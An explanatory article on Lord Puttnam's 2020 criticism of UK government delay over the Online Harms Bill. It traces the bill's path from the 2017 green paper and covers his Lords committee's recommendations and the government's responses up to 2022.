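# Lord Puttnam's criticism of government delay on online harms legislation

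## What was the Online Harms Bill, and what was Lord Puttnam's part in it?

The Online Harms Bill was a law that the UK government promised in 2019 and 2020 and that Parliament eventually passed as the Online Safety Act 2023. It was meant to make internet companies answer to a regulator for harm that people suffer through their services. In the spring of 2020 the government had still not published a bill, and the name referred to a set of proposals on which ministers had been consulting, in one form or another, since 2017. David Puttnam, a film producer and Labour member of the House of Lords, chaired a parliamentary committee with a strong interest in those proposals. In 2020 he complained publicly that they might not take effect until 2023 or 2024.

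### How a promise becomes law

A British law of this kind usually starts as a discussion paper. According to UK Parliament's public guide *What is a Draft bill?*, a green paper puts forward ideas that are open to discussion, while a white paper states more definite intentions. These names are conventions rather than formal definitions. Neither paper changes the law, and a government can stop after either. Ministers normally invite comments for some weeks and then publish a consultation response, summarising the comments and setting out what they now intend to do.

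The government may next publish a draft bill for comment before formally introducing the bill to Parliament. A committee of MPs, peers or both takes evidence on the draft and recommends changes. This stage, called pre-legislative scrutiny, is optional, according to *The legislative process in parliament*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank. It adds months, but changes are easier to make at this point than later.

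A government department needs a cabinet committee's approval to introduce a bill, which is the formal start of its passage through Parliament. The UK Government's guide *Legislative process* describes how departments bid for a place in the programme for each parliamentary session, which lasts about a year. The committee weighs the bids on factors including political urgency and how far the work on each bill has progressed, and it must also clear the text before introduction. Each House then debates the bill's principles, goes through the text line by line and votes on amendments, and the two Houses pass the bill back and forth until they agree on the wording. This can take days for an emergency bill or a year for a large one. The bill then becomes an Act when it receives Royal Assent, the monarch's formal agreement.

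Even then, companies may have no new rules to follow. Most provisions come into effect either after a set period, commonly two months, or on a date the government chooses, and ministers may have to make further regulations first. If an Act leaves the detail to a regulator, the wait is likely to be longer because the regulator must first write its rules. Forecasting when such a law will start to affect companies means guessing the length of each of these stages, and the government mostly controls the timing until the bill is introduced.

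### From green paper to white paper

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took the first step on 11 October 2017 with its Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper. In a written statement to the Commons, *Wednesday 11th October 2017*, the culture secretary, Karen Bradley (2017), tied it to a manifesto promise to "make Britain the safest place in the world to be online". The department proposed measures that were mild compared with that promise. The UK Government's press release, *Making Britain the safest place in the world to be online*, listed a code of practice for social media companies, an industry levy to fund awareness-raising, an annual report on how platforms handled abuse, and help for start-ups that wanted to build in safety features. Comments closed on 7 December, and the department expected to reply early in 2018.

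Ministers replied in May 2018. The Open Rights Group's *Government Response to the Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper* notes that they now had legislation in view, which the green paper had not proposed in any comparable form. *Background*, from the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), describes plans for a code of practice and a requirement for companies to produce transparency reports. Ministers had concluded that only a fairly small group of larger companies was engaging with their voluntary approach. They also cited the consultation, in which 60 per cent of respondents had witnessed inappropriate or harmful behaviour online and only 41 per cent thought that social media companies took their concerns seriously. Respondents to a consultation on internet safety are not a random sample, so these figures are better evidence of frustration among people who already cared about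 the subject than of the general public's experience.

DCMS and the Home Office published the Online Harms White Paper on 8 April 2019, eighteen months after the green paper. Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, told the Commons that "the era of self-regulation of the internet must end" (Parallel Parliament, *Online Harms White Paper*, 2019).

### What the white paper proposed

The UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) centred on a statutory duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to keep their users safe. Ministers took the test of what is "reasonably practicable" from health and safety law, so a small forum would not have to do as much as a giant platform. The duty also covered people who had never signed up to a service, since they could still be harmed there, for example if their intimate pictures circulated without their consent.

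A regulator would turn this general duty into codes of practice on matters such as staffing, moderation and technology. A company could depart from a code if it showed the regulator that its own method would work at least as well. Companies would have much less room to depart from the codes on terrorist content and child sexual abuse, which the Home Secretary would have to approve. Ministers were sure that the regulator should be able to issue fines, demand a plan to put things right through a formal notice, and publicly announce a company's failure. They asked for views on three harsher sanctions: requiring businesses such as app stores and search engines to cut off an offending company, having internet providers block its service in the UK, and holding senior managers personally liable.

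The regime would apply only to companies that let people share or find material posted by users, or interact with one another. These included search engines, messaging services, discussion forums and shops with customer reviews, as well as social networks. Ministers excluded harms to organisations, harms from hacking or breaches of data protection law, and anything on the dark web, on the grounds that other laws or programmes dealt with them.

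Ministers sorted the remaining harms by how clearly each could be defined. Terrorist content and child sexual abuse went into the clear group, while cyberbullying, the advocacy of self-harm and disinformation (false content spread knowingly) went into the less clear one. Misinformation, which is false content that people pass on in good faith, was not on the list, although ministers acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that inaccurate information can be harmful whatever the intent. They also promised that the regulator would not be responsible for policing truth and accuracy online. This left it unclear how far the proposals would protect public debate.

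The white paper left open who the regulator would be. Ministers asked whether to create a new body or use an existing one, and they named Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, only as a strong candidate to do the job for an interim period. They gave no date for a bill, saying only that legislation would follow the consultation response "when parliamentary time allows". *The Online Harms White Paper*, a commentary from the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, found the government's document in some respects more like a green paper because it asked so many questions. That was a fair remark, and it mattered for the timetable because ministers would still have to make every decision they put off in April 2019 before anybody could draft a bill.

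Pressure for a law also came from outside Whitehall. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged fourteen, and it later emerged that she had seen a large amount of harmful material on social media. Her father, Ian Russell, became a prominent campaigner. In *Can we legislate for online safety?*, the media scholar David Buckingham describes how newspaper coverage of her case and pressure on the government grew after the inquest in 2022. It is less clear how much her death influenced the ministers who wrote the earlier white paper, but they did include the encouragement of suicide and the advocacy of self-harm among the harms that companies would have to tackle.

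### Where the proposals stood in spring 2020

The consultation on the white paper closed on 1 July 2019 with more than 2,400 responses. In February 2020 ministers published an initial, partial response, the UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2020), which has the same title as the white paper itself. They were now "minded" to appoint Ofcom, citing its experience and its existing relationships with many of the big online companies. They estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of UK businesses would come under the duty of care.

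Ministers also made some concessions to critics who feared for free speech. The regulator would not make platforms remove specific legal content. Companies would instead have to state what they allowed and enforce those terms consistently, with stronger protection for children. Ministers postponed their decision on blocking and the liability of senior managers to a full response, which they promised for the spring.

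The proposals had reached the third stage, the consultation response, which was still unfinished. There was no draft bill, and pre-legislative scrutiny and all the later stages were still to come. Ministers called online harms "a key legislative priority" but still said the bill depended on parliamentary time being available, much as they had ten months earlier. The changes of culture secretary cannot have helped. Each of the three papers came out under a different one, the last under Baroness Morgan of Cotes, and by April 2020 Oliver Dowden had the job.

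### Puttnam's earlier committees

Puttnam sat in the Lords from October 1997 to October 2021 and had experience of pre-legislative scrutiny. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, the official list of his posts, shows him on two joint committees of MPs and peers that examined draft bills. The first examined the draft Communications Bill from 29 April to 7 November 2002. That bill led to the Communications Act 2003, which gave Ofcom its powers. In 2020, ministers wanted to put Ofcom in charge of online harms.

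Lord Puttnam writes in *Public Service*, on his own website, that he chaired the 2002 committee. Parliament's list includes him as a member but does not mark him as chair, though it does mark him as chair of two later committees. Other accounts of his career agree with him, so the older official data is probably incomplete.

There is no such doubt about the joint committee on the draft Climate Change Bill, which he joined on 23 January 2007, chaired from 25 January and left on 3 August. He spent a little over six months on each of these committees, which shows roughly how long it takes to scrutinise a draft bill. An online harms bill might well have needed longer because it covered so many kinds of harm and company, but nothing in his experience suggested that this stage had to take years.

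Lord Puttnam then served on the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence from 29 June 2017 to 13 March 2018, though he did not chair it. The committee concluded that the UK was well placed to lead in AI and should put ethics at the centre of AI development.

### The Puttnam committee

The House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies on 13 June 2019, two months after the white paper, with Puttnam in the chair. This time he had no draft bill to examine. The House of Lords' *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* (2020) gives the committee's remit as "to consider democracy and digital technologies". Members read "democracy" broadly, as something that happens between elections as well as at them.

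Thirteen peers from across the House served on the committee at a time. Baroness McGregor-Smith replaced Lord Dobbs in July 2019. Lord Black of Brentwood and Lord Holmes of Richmond were Conservatives, Lord German and Lord Scriven were Liberal Democrats, and Lord Knight of Weymouth and Baroness Morris of Yardley were Labour, like Puttnam. Baroness Kidron was a crossbencher, a peer with no party allegiance.

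Politics and the pandemic disrupted the committee's work. The government suspended Parliament in September 2019, the Supreme Court annulled the suspension two weeks later, and the general election of 12 December ended both that Parliament and the committee. The Lords re-appointed the committee on 22 October 2019 and again on 22 January 2020, and moved its deadline from 31 March to 23 June. During the pandemic, members had to question ministers and agree their report by video. The committee still gathered 83 written submissions and heard 66 witnesses. According to the official record, Puttnam's chairmanship ended on 16 June 2020, the date on the order to print the report, which was published on 29 June. The committee reported within about a year despite facing the same election and pandemic as DCMS, though a report is much easier to write than a law.

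The committee was mainly concerned with elections, public debate and trust, rather than child safety, which was prominent in the white paper. Its interest in the online harms proposals was in who could hold platforms to account for their influence on public debate. The government proposed to do this through a duty of care. The committee accepted that framework, assumed that Ofcom would be the regulator, and fitted its own recommendations on platforms into the scheme, but said they should stand alone if ministers dropped it. Much of what Puttnam and the other members wanted therefore depended on a bill that the government had not yet published, even in draft.

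## What did Puttnam say in 2020, and where did the dates 2023 and 2024 come from?

On 22 January 2020, the day the Lords re-appointed his committee, Puttnam wrote to Baroness Morgan, then the culture secretary, about the committee's analysis of 14 earlier reports on digital technology and democracy. Morgan (2020) quoted his four questions in her reply of 3 February. He asked whether she agreed with the analysis, why the government had "only managed to respond to seven of the 14 reports", how one bill could deal with so many topics, and how much importance ministers placed on a working democracy in a digital world.

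The backlog was a little smaller than it looked, because ministers had since answered a Commons committee's report on digital government and planned no reply to another of the 14, whose recommendations were mainly for the Commons itself. For several others, Morgan could offer only talks with the people responsible for them. She expected to publish an initial response on online harms shortly but gave no date for a bill. Covid-19, which ministers later cited as a reason for delay, cannot explain this backlog, because Puttnam wrote his letter two months before the first lockdown.

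### The hearing of 12 May

Three ministers, including Caroline Dinenage, the minister for digital and culture at DCMS, appeared by video before the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee on 12 May. The committee's official transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), shows that Lord German, not Puttnam, pressed her on the timetable. German told her that the NSPCC, a child protection charity, had put together ministers' statements and thought the bill might not get through Parliament until 2023. Dinenage answered that she wanted to legislate as soon as possible but had to get it right.

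German asked about the timetable twice more. Dinenage had hoped to publish the full consultation response over the summer and now hoped to do so by the end of 2020, but she would not say when a bill would follow. When German suggested that Parliament was unlikely to see one "until 2021 at the earliest", Dinenage replied that he was tempting her to commit to dates and that she could not. Baroness Kidron said, "I can hear you trying not to answer the timetable question", and pointed out that several culture secretaries had promised much the same thing.

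Children's organisations kept pressing for legislation over the following weeks. The Children's Charities' Coalition on Internet Safety's *Children in the online environment* (2020), a letter to ministers dated 18 May, argued that a bill was urgently needed, and the coalition sent a copy to Puttnam's committee. On 29 May the NSPCC asked the prime minister to promise a law within 18 months, which would have meant an Act by the end of November 2021. The IWF (2020), a charity that fights child sexual abuse images online, supported the call. The NSPCC's date of 2023 was therefore a warning about delay, and the charity evidently thought a law could be passed much sooner. The IWF's *Delays to Online Harms legislation 'regrettable' says Government* (2020) records that a Home Office minister, Baroness Williams, conceded on 4 June that the delays were regrettable.

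### The report, the radio interview and after

The dates appeared in the House of Lords committee's report on 29 June. In paragraph 83, the committee described the slow sequence of government papers since 2017 and noted that Dinenage "was unable to confirm" that a draft bill would reach Parliament before the end of 2021. The committee called this "unacceptable" and warned that the bill "may not come into effect until late 2023 or 2024". In paragraph 84, it told the government to introduce legislation within a year, by the end of June 2021. It also wanted draft legislation before Parliament "without delay", so it presumably expected a draft in 2020, a short period of scrutiny and a formal bill by the following summer.

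Puttnam was blunter in his own statement to the press that day. UK Parliament's *Democracy under threat from ‘pandemic of misinformation’ online, say Lords Committee* quotes him as saying that, from what the committee had been told, the law "may not be in place until 2024" on "the current schedule". He was less precise than the report. He left out "late 2023", and "in place" could mean either that Parliament had passed the law or that companies had to obey it. Ministers had not published a schedule, and the committee had been complaining about that.

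He also gave an interview to the BBC's *Today* programme. According to the BBC's *Online Harms bill*, he said "I'm afraid we laughed", apparently about the minister's refusal to commit herself. He accused the government of having "managed to lose somehow" a bill that it had paraded as very important, and said, "It's finished". He added that if the law took effect in 2024, that would be seven years from conception, and "in the technology world that's two lifetimes". DCMS replied that it would introduce the legislation as soon as possible and have it ready in that parliamentary session. "It's finished" was an exaggeration, since his own committee had just published a long list of things it wanted the bill to do.

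In July, when a Commons committee reported on misinformation during the pandemic, Puttnam repeated his demand, this time without giving dates. In UK Parliament's *Lord Puttnam response to DCMS Committee report on COVID-19 misinformation*, he called a bill "an absolute priority for any Government wishing to protect its citizens". He asked specifically for a bill that would tackle misinformation, so he was arguing about the law's content as well as its timing. In October, seven peers including Puttnam wrote to the prime minister to ask for more clarity about the proposals (Puttnam, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020).

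### How the committee could have reached 2023 or 2024

The NSPCC was estimating when the bill would get through Parliament, while the committee was forecasting when it would come into effect. If Parliament passed a bill during 2023, companies would very probably not have to obey most of it until 2024 or later, because the regulator would first have to write its codes of practice. The Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of data protection rules for services that children use, was already finished, yet Dinenage told the committee at the same hearing that she expected it to take effect about a year after Parliament approved it.

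The committee did not explain how it reached its dates, but they are easy to reconstruct. If ministers published a draft bill at the very end of 2021, pre-legislative scrutiny could last until the middle of 2022. Ministers would then need a little time to revise the text, and a large bill can take a year to pass through both Houses, so Royal Assent would come in the second half of 2023. Provisions usually take effect two months later, which gives late 2023, and any extra work for the regulator would push the date into 2024. The forecast is therefore reasonable, if anything slightly optimistic about the regulator. But it depends heavily on when the draft bill is published. If the draft came out a year earlier, every later date would also be a year earlier.

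Puttnam counted his "seven years" from 2017. DCMS published its green paper on 11 October of that year, so late 2023 would be about six years later, and the full seven would be up only in October 2024. Counting to the middle of 2024 gives about six years from May 2018, when ministers first had legislation in view, and about five from the white paper. Seven was the longest count he could fairly have used, but even five years is a long time for a measure that ministers were calling a priority.

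### What Dinenage had committed to

The weakest part of the forecast is the date that the committee attached to Dinenage. The report bases its statement about the end of 2021 on her exchange with Lord German on 12 May, but nobody mentioned the end of 2021 in it. German asked about "2021 at the earliest", and the words "end of the year" referred to the consultation response, which was due in 2020. The committee's sentence is narrowly true, because Dinenage would not give any date and so did not confirm that one, but it gives the impression that she had been asked about a particular deadline and would not meet it. UK Parliament's *Democracy and Digital Technologies* (2019), a list of the committee's publications, includes a letter from her dated 29 May. The letter may have given the committee better grounds, but the report does not cite it for this claim.

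Later accounts made the minister sound even firmer. In the report's text she was "unable to confirm" a date, but in a timeline on the same page the government "refuses to commit". The BBC, paraphrasing the report, wrote that she "would not commit" to a draft bill before the end of 2021. Kent, Kirkham and Ward, three members of the Children's Media Foundation's executive committee, then printed nearly the same words as a direct quotation from her, and misdated the hearing to June instead of May. She said nothing of the kind at the hearing. The three also quoted Puttnam's "two lifetimes" remark with an extra line about a child's world that is not in the BBC's article. That line may come from the broadcast, but the BBC's shorter version is safer to quote. The campaign group Clean Up the Internet wrote, more accurately, that at the hearing she could not give firm dates.

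Dinenage was a little more forthcoming before MPs the next day. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), she denied that there was any "massive delay". She expected to publish the full response probably in the autumn, with legislation to follow "in quite short order". Julian Knight, who chaired the Commons committee on DCMS, asked whether the bill would come in the current session of Parliament. She called this an ambition, then a "very clear aspiration". When Knight objected that an aspiration was not a commitment, she called it an intention. Two days later, in the written answer *Internet*, Dinenage (2020) said only that the full response would come later that year.

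Puttnam's committee labelled its report as belonging to the 2019 to 2021 session, so a bill within the session meant a bill in 2021 at the latest. Ministers' stated aim was therefore earlier than readers of paragraph 83 would have guessed. But Knight reminded Dinenage that the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, had told his committee only three weeks before that the bill would come in that session, after pre-legislative scrutiny. Dinenage had turned that statement into an intention, which gave people good reason to plan for a longer delay. Puttnam's committee was right to be suspicious, but it should have presented the end of 2021 as its own assumption.

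### The argument for speed

Puttnam thought the delay mattered partly because people were coming to harm in the meantime. His press statement pointed to false claims about Covid-19 that could damage people's health. At the hearing, Kidron added a warning from the police chief Simon Bailey about the number of 16- to 24-year-olds viewing child sexual abuse material. Nobody disputed the harm, but it was harder to say how much of it a new law would prevent, because some of the worst material was already illegal. Dinenage noted that existing criminal law covered people who encouraged others to damage phone masts. She also thought companies knew from the white paper what was coming and should already be preparing for it. If they did, each month of waiting would do less harm than Puttnam feared.

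During the pandemic, WhatsApp limited how often users could forward a message and YouTube put up banners linking to NHS advice, all without a new law. Puttnam concluded that the companies could have been doing far more all along, and he asked Dinenage not to let them slip back afterwards. At the hearing, she had praised Facebook for contacting people who had engaged with false claims about the virus. The next day, Knight told her that Facebook had just emailed him to say the scheme was not yet running. This small example supports Puttnam's view that ministers should not rely on what companies say they will do.

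He also argued that technology moves faster than the law. The committee noted in its report that the green paper had come thirteen years after the founding of Facebook. At the hearing, Baroness Morris, a former minister, worried that by the time the government found room for a bill it would be "solving a problem from two years ago". Kent and colleagues recall that TikTok, for example, had not launched when their foundation answered an online safety consultation in 2016. By 2020, about one in seven older children used it, according to the House of Lords report.

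On its own, this argument would apply even if the bill had passed in 2021 instead of 2023, since no parliament can legislate as fast as a company can release an app. Puttnam's case is stronger when the design of the law is considered. Sarah Connolly, a DCMS official, had told the committee that ministers liked the duty of care because it was flexible, and a regulator can rewrite a code of practice much more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. If the details could change later, ministers had less reason to delay the bill until they had settled all of them.

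Puttnam drew his point about lobbying from his own experience. He told Dinenage that energy companies had lobbied on a "quite colossal" scale over the Climate Change Bill, and that the committee he chaired at the time had given ministers a visible counterweight. His committee's report also urged the government not to flinch in the face of lobbying by "Big Tech". Puttnam's argument was an analogy, and he offered no evidence that lobbying had held up this bill, though a company might prefer to delay a law that could fine it. A simpler explanation was that there had been an election and a pandemic, and ministers still had difficult decisions to make.

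His remedy would also have taken time. He recommended pre-legislative scrutiny by a committee of both Houses and promised that it would need "eight weeks max", though his climate committee had taken longer. Dinenage said she was persuaded of the value of such a committee but had deadlines to think about, which was a fair reply given that he was asking her to hurry. A committee that finished in eight weeks would have been worth having, particularly if it settled arguments that would otherwise hold up the bill later.

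The argument Puttnam cared about most concerned trust. In his foreword to the report he wrote that without trust "democracy as we know it will simply decline into irrelevance". At the end of the hearing he told ministers that hostile groups can do enormous damage just by getting enough people to doubt that democracy is honest, without persuading anybody of anything in particular. Dinenage was more optimistic about people's doubts. She cited an Ofcom survey in which 54 per cent of internet users thought that some of the factual information they found online was true, and took this as a sign that they were reading critically. The survey cannot settle the matter, because somebody can distrust a Facebook post and still trust an election result.

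Puttnam himself supplied evidence that platforms were only part of the problem. He told the ministers that both the Conservative and Labour parties had refused to appear before his committee, and that some of the written evidence they eventually sent was "downright untrue". An online harms law would do nothing about that. In UK Parliament's *Shocking events in Washington demonstrate need for robust Online Harms Bill*, he called the January 2021 attack on the Capitol an example of how online rhetoric "can provoke dangerous real world actions", and complained that false claims about elections were still spreading. But Morgan had told him a year earlier that the government's framework would deal with content that was illegal or harmful to individuals. Passing that law sooner would have done little for trust in elections unless ministers also widened it.

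## What did his committee ask for, and how did the government answer?

The committee had asked ministers to widen the law. Its 45 recommendations covered electoral law, schools, local news and other subjects, and more than a dozen dealt directly with regulating platforms. Ministers answered them piecemeal. Baroness Barran, a DCMS minister, took questions in the Lords on 16 July 2020 and called the committee's report "an exemplar of rigour", as Parallel Parliament's *Digital Platforms* (2020) records, but she avoided committing herself on most of the detail. Peers who read the government's formal reply found little in it. The reply came out on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's catalogue entry *Government Response to the report* (2020).

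The government gave more specific answers later. Ministers published their full response to the white paper consultation shortly before Christmas 2020. In a debate on 11 March 2022, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, by then a DCMS minister, went through many of the recommendations (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology (Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee Report)*, 2022).

### Misinformation and harm to democracy

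The committee wanted the bill to make clear that it covered misinformation and disinformation. Ofcom would then write a code of practice. If an accredited fact-checker identified a claim as misinformation, every platform would have to label it and stop recommending it to new audiences, but would not have to delete it. The committee also wanted funding that kept the fact-checkers independent of both the government and the platforms, and an open database of what they had checked.

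The committee then asked for the duty of care to cover "generic harm to our democracy" as well as harm to particular people. Sarah Connolly, the DCMS official, had told members that ministers wanted a narrow law about harm to individuals. Tony Close, then a director at Ofcom, thought there was no clear line between the two, since a false claim about coronavirus could hurt both the person who believed it and society as a whole. The committee argued in the House of Lords report that people also suffer individually when they lose democratic rights such as free expression. That argument works well for abuse, which can drive a particular person out of public debate, but is less convincing for a false claim about an election, which may leave no single reader noticeably worse off.

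Ministers accepted only part of the first request. In *Online Harms*, a commentary on the government's response, Carnegie UK regretted that action on misinformation among adults would be limited to cases of significant physical or psychological harm to individuals. In January 2021 Puttnam complained in *The violence in Washington shows the government must bring tech giants into line* that the full response did not mention a duty of care towards democracy.

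Parkinson told the Lords that misinformation and disinformation were within the scope of the bill, as the committee had recommended. He then described that scope as illegal content, content harmful to children, and certain types of legal content harmful to adults. That could include a false cure for Covid-19, but probably not a false story about how officials had counted the votes, unless the story broke some other law. He also said voters should judge the accuracy of campaign material for themselves, and "state quangos" should not regulate what candidates and parties told them. That view is defensible, but it meant ministers had refused the part of the recommendation Puttnam cared about most.

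### Content that platforms recommend

The committee proposed making platforms liable for harmful but legal content that they ranked, recommended or targeted at users. A platform would become responsible for an item once it had spread widely enough, or if it came from somebody with a large audience.

The committee took this idea from academics and campaigners who distinguished free speech from free reach. Jennifer Cobbe, of the University of Cambridge, told members that a conspiracy video seen by ten people was not a problem for public policy, but that it became one when a platform's recommendation system showed it to a large audience alongside a lot of similar material. If the platform stopped recommending the video, people could still search for it or send it to one another, so this would restrict free expression less than taking it down. The committee noted that the boxer Amir Khan and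 the actor Woody Harrelson had shared a false theory linking Covid-19 to 5G with their 1.3 million and two million Instagram followers respectively.

The companies wanted lighter regulation. Facebook argued that regulators should focus on its processes, because targets for particular results could create perverse incentives. Its UK policy manager, Karim Palant, hoped for several rounds of conversation with the regulator before any fines. Vint Cerf of Google told the committee that machine learning systems were brittle and could fail because of changes too small for a person to notice. The committee accepted this as a real technical limit but still thought platforms should have to prevent harm, even where no code of practice set out how.

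That was a strict rule, and the committee did not set its most important number, the threshold at which it would apply. It said only that this would vary with the size and type of platform and the seriousness of the harm. In Henson's magazine interview *Lord Puttnam*, Puttnam later mentioned 5,000 followers as a point at which somebody should have to validate what they were saying. Plenty of local campaigners and small businesses have that many, so the rule would affect a great deal of ordinary speech, and platforms might well stop recommending anything contentious to be safe.

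Lord Holmes, a member of the committee, put the proposal to Barran in July 2020. She replied that platforms would have a proportionate duty of care: "the higher the harm, the greater the duty". She did not mention audience size. In 2022 Parkinson said that companies would have to mitigate the risks of harm associated with their algorithms. This was closer to regulating platforms' processes, as Facebook had asked, than to making platforms liable for what they recommended.

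Puttnam also objected to how much weight ministers gave to companies' own terms and conditions. He told Henson that the terms should have to reflect the regulator's code, "not the other way round". His committee had been less firm about this in 2020. Its proposed code on content moderation would have made companies publish clear rules with examples, explain how to appeal, and apply the rules consistently, but the companies would still have written many of the rules themselves.

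### Fines, blocking and audits

The committee asked for fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global turnover. It also wanted Ofcom to have the power to make internet providers block platforms that repeatedly broke the rules. Ministers had postponed a decision on that power in February 2020.

The government went further than the committee on enforcement. Parkinson announced maximum fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of global annual turnover, whichever was higher, and said Ofcom would be able to ask the courts to block sites. The £18 million figure would matter mainly for smaller companies, because 10 per cent of a giant platform's turnover is far more.

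The committee wanted both platforms and Ofcom to audit algorithms. Platforms would check how every substantial change to their recommendation systems affected groups that the Equality Act 2010 protects, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people, and would show Ofcom the results on request. Ofcom would carry out its own periodic audits, with access to the systems' training data and full information about what they were recommending. It would also be able to demand any other data it needed to enforce the duty of care. Lord Holmes told Computer Weekly that of course there would be resistance.

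In his January 2021 article, Puttnam gave examples of what such audits might catch. His committee had heard evidence that Google had suggested to users that Muslims do not pay council tax. It had also heard what he called credible accusations that Google had reduced the voices of LGBT+ people on YouTube. He argued that companies could not disclaim responsibility for what their systems did when they had designed them without adequate testing.

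Ministers gave Ofcom most of the powers it would need for its own audits. Parkinson said it could examine algorithms using its powers to obtain information, enter premises, and inspect, operate and in some cases seize equipment. He did not mention any duty on companies to audit each change themselves. The committee had also recommended that Ofcom be able to compel platforms to help with research in the public interest, but Parkinson offered only a report from Ofcom on researchers' access to data, with guidance if necessary.

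### An ombudsman for users

The committee's most ambitious proposal was an independent ombudsman that people could appeal to if they thought a platform had treated them badly in deciding what to remove or leave up. The ombudsman's rulings would bind the platform and set standards for later decisions about UK users. A platform could still remove material for good cause.

There was evidence that the existing arrangements were poor. In a poll by the think tank Doteveryone, about a quarter of respondents said they had reported something online and nothing had happened. Sarah Roberts, an academic at UCLA, had found that moderators in the Philippines had roughly half a minute to decide whether to remove certain types of content. Facebook was creating an Oversight Board to hear appeals, but the board's rulings would bind the company only because it had promised to accept them, and only on individual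 pieces of content.

Dinenage objected that the number of complaints could overwhelm an ombudsman. The committee replied that an ombudsman could choose the cases that would make the most difference and use each ruling to settle many similar ones. In support, it quoted a Facebook manager who had told the researcher Tarleton Gillespie that, on a large enough network, no case is truly unique. This is a good answer to the problem of deciding cases, but somebody would still have to read the complaints to find the ones that mattered, and the committee did not estimate how many people that would take.

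In March 2022, nearly two years after the committee had proposed an ombudsman, the government was still considering the idea. By then Parkinson had a different worry, that companies might take less responsibility for their users' complaints if an ombudsman could deal with them. He preferred to give every company a legal duty to run effective reporting and complaints systems. The risk is real, but it depends on how the scheme works. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had suggested in 2019 that an ombudsman should handle only complaints that the user and the platform had failed to settle, so companies would still have to deal with complaints first.

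### Who would watch the regulator?

Nearly all these proposals would have given Ofcom more power. The Open Rights Group objected that the committee put too much trust in a state regulator.

Puttnam and his colleagues had seen at least part of this danger. They pointed to Singapore, where a law allowed the government to remove information it considered false. The government first used the law against posts criticising it. They recommended that a joint committee of MPs and peers, with no government majority, examine Ofcom's codes of practice and make sure Ofcom had enough money for the work. The committee would also set the ombudsman's budget and could veto the choice of chief executive.

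These safeguards would make it harder for a minister to pressure Ofcom, but they would offer less help to someone who thought Ofcom or an accredited fact-checker had got the facts wrong. Baroness Fox of Buckley made this point in the 2022 debate, according to Parallel Parliament. She cited the theory that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Social media platforms had treated it as dangerous misinformation, although she said some scientists had privately thought it plausible. People who learned of this would trust the authorities less, whereas the committee wanted to increase trust.

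Her example is a serious problem for the proposed misinformation code. Once a fact-checker had flagged the theory, every platform would have had to stop recommending it to new people. The posts would have stayed online, so the code would have been milder than the removals Fox complained about, but a mistaken label would have appeared on every platform at once.

### The ministers' case for taking longer

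The committee wanted a bill within a year of its report. Ministers replied that an election and then Covid-19 had interrupted their work, that no other country had passed a law quite like this one, and that they had to balance people's safety against the interests of business and free expression. If ministers defined harm too broadly, companies facing large fines would have a strong incentive to remove lawful posts, and Parliament might take years to correct the mistake.

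Much of the evidence in the House of Lords report supports them. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, had warned that the government's framework would restrict speech on much broader grounds than existing law. Connolly explained that machines struggle to tell whether a word is being used as a slur or has been reclaimed by the group it was aimed at. Dinenage said many countries were watching what the UK did, and the committee worried that a careless law would help authoritarian governments justify their own.

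The committee also asked for a bigger bill, with a duty towards democracy, an ombudsman and a rule about virality. Each would have needed careful drafting and started new arguments in Parliament. The committee wanted an urgent review of five regulators' digital expertise too, in time to inform the bill. All this would have been hard to do in twelve months, and some of the additions could have waited for a later Act.

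But the need for care explains only part of the delay. The white paper consultation closed in July 2019, and ministers took until December 2020 to publish their full response. In July 2020 Barran said that the response would come "in the next few months", with legislation to follow, but gave no date for the bill. Puttnam tried to get both speed and care by proposing a joint committee that would sit for at most eight weeks. The Lords debated his report more than eight months after the deadline it had set for a bill. By then ministers had published a draft, which a joint committee had examined, but they had not introduced the bill itself. Parkinson told peers that they would not have to wait much longer.

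### How Puttnam and his colleagues judged the response

In his Shirley Williams Memorial Lecture of 15 October, published as *Lord Puttnam announces retirement from House of Lords*, Puttnam (2021) called the government's response to his report "lamentable". He said it read as if a robot had written it, "and 'the computer said no'". He complained that ministers had made little attempt to address the committee's evidence, let alone improve on its suggestions. He had expected them to take some notice of a unanimous report, and he told Henson that the support of the committee's four Conservative members might have surprised the government.

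He also thought the draft bill did too little about personal responsibility and offered too little redress for the harm that misinformation did to society. "Fines have never been enough," he said. He believed from his experience on company boards that directors paid attention when a risk register showed they could be personally liable. He compared social media companies with the American tobacco companies. He recalled tobacco executives swearing to Congress in 1994 that nicotine was not harmful, though they had actually denied that it was addictive. The tobacco industry later agreed to pay more than $200 billion without anyone admitting personal responsibility.

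Puttnam had become tougher since 2020, when his committee asked for fines and blocking but made no recommendation on directors' liability. Ministers were planning to hold powers over individuals in reserve, and he told Henson he did not know whether this would frighten the board of Google or Facebook. His claim about boards is plausible, but the tobacco comparison shows only that a company can pay an enormous sum without admitting fault, not that the threat of prosecution would have made its executives behave better.

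In the same lecture, Puttnam explained why he was retiring from the Lords, which he left on 27 October 2021, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Puttnam*. One reason was the response to his report, a response he called disheartening. He was also angry about ministers' conduct during the Brexit debates. In addition, he had once recommended that peers normally retire at eighty or after fifteen years of active service, and he was now eighty and had served for twenty-four years.

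When the Lords debated the report the following March, Lord Puttnam watched from the steps of the Throne but could not speak, and Lord Lipsey, a Labour member of the committee, opened in his place. According to Parallel Parliament, Lipsey found the September 2020 response "rather depressing" and contrasted the committee's high ambitions with the government's low ones. He gave ministers some credit for their work on digital literacy and on imprints, the labels that show who is behind a political advertisement. His most detailed complaints were about electoral law. For example, the committee had wanted wider disclosure of campaign spending, and ministers had answered that they must not "overburden campaigners".

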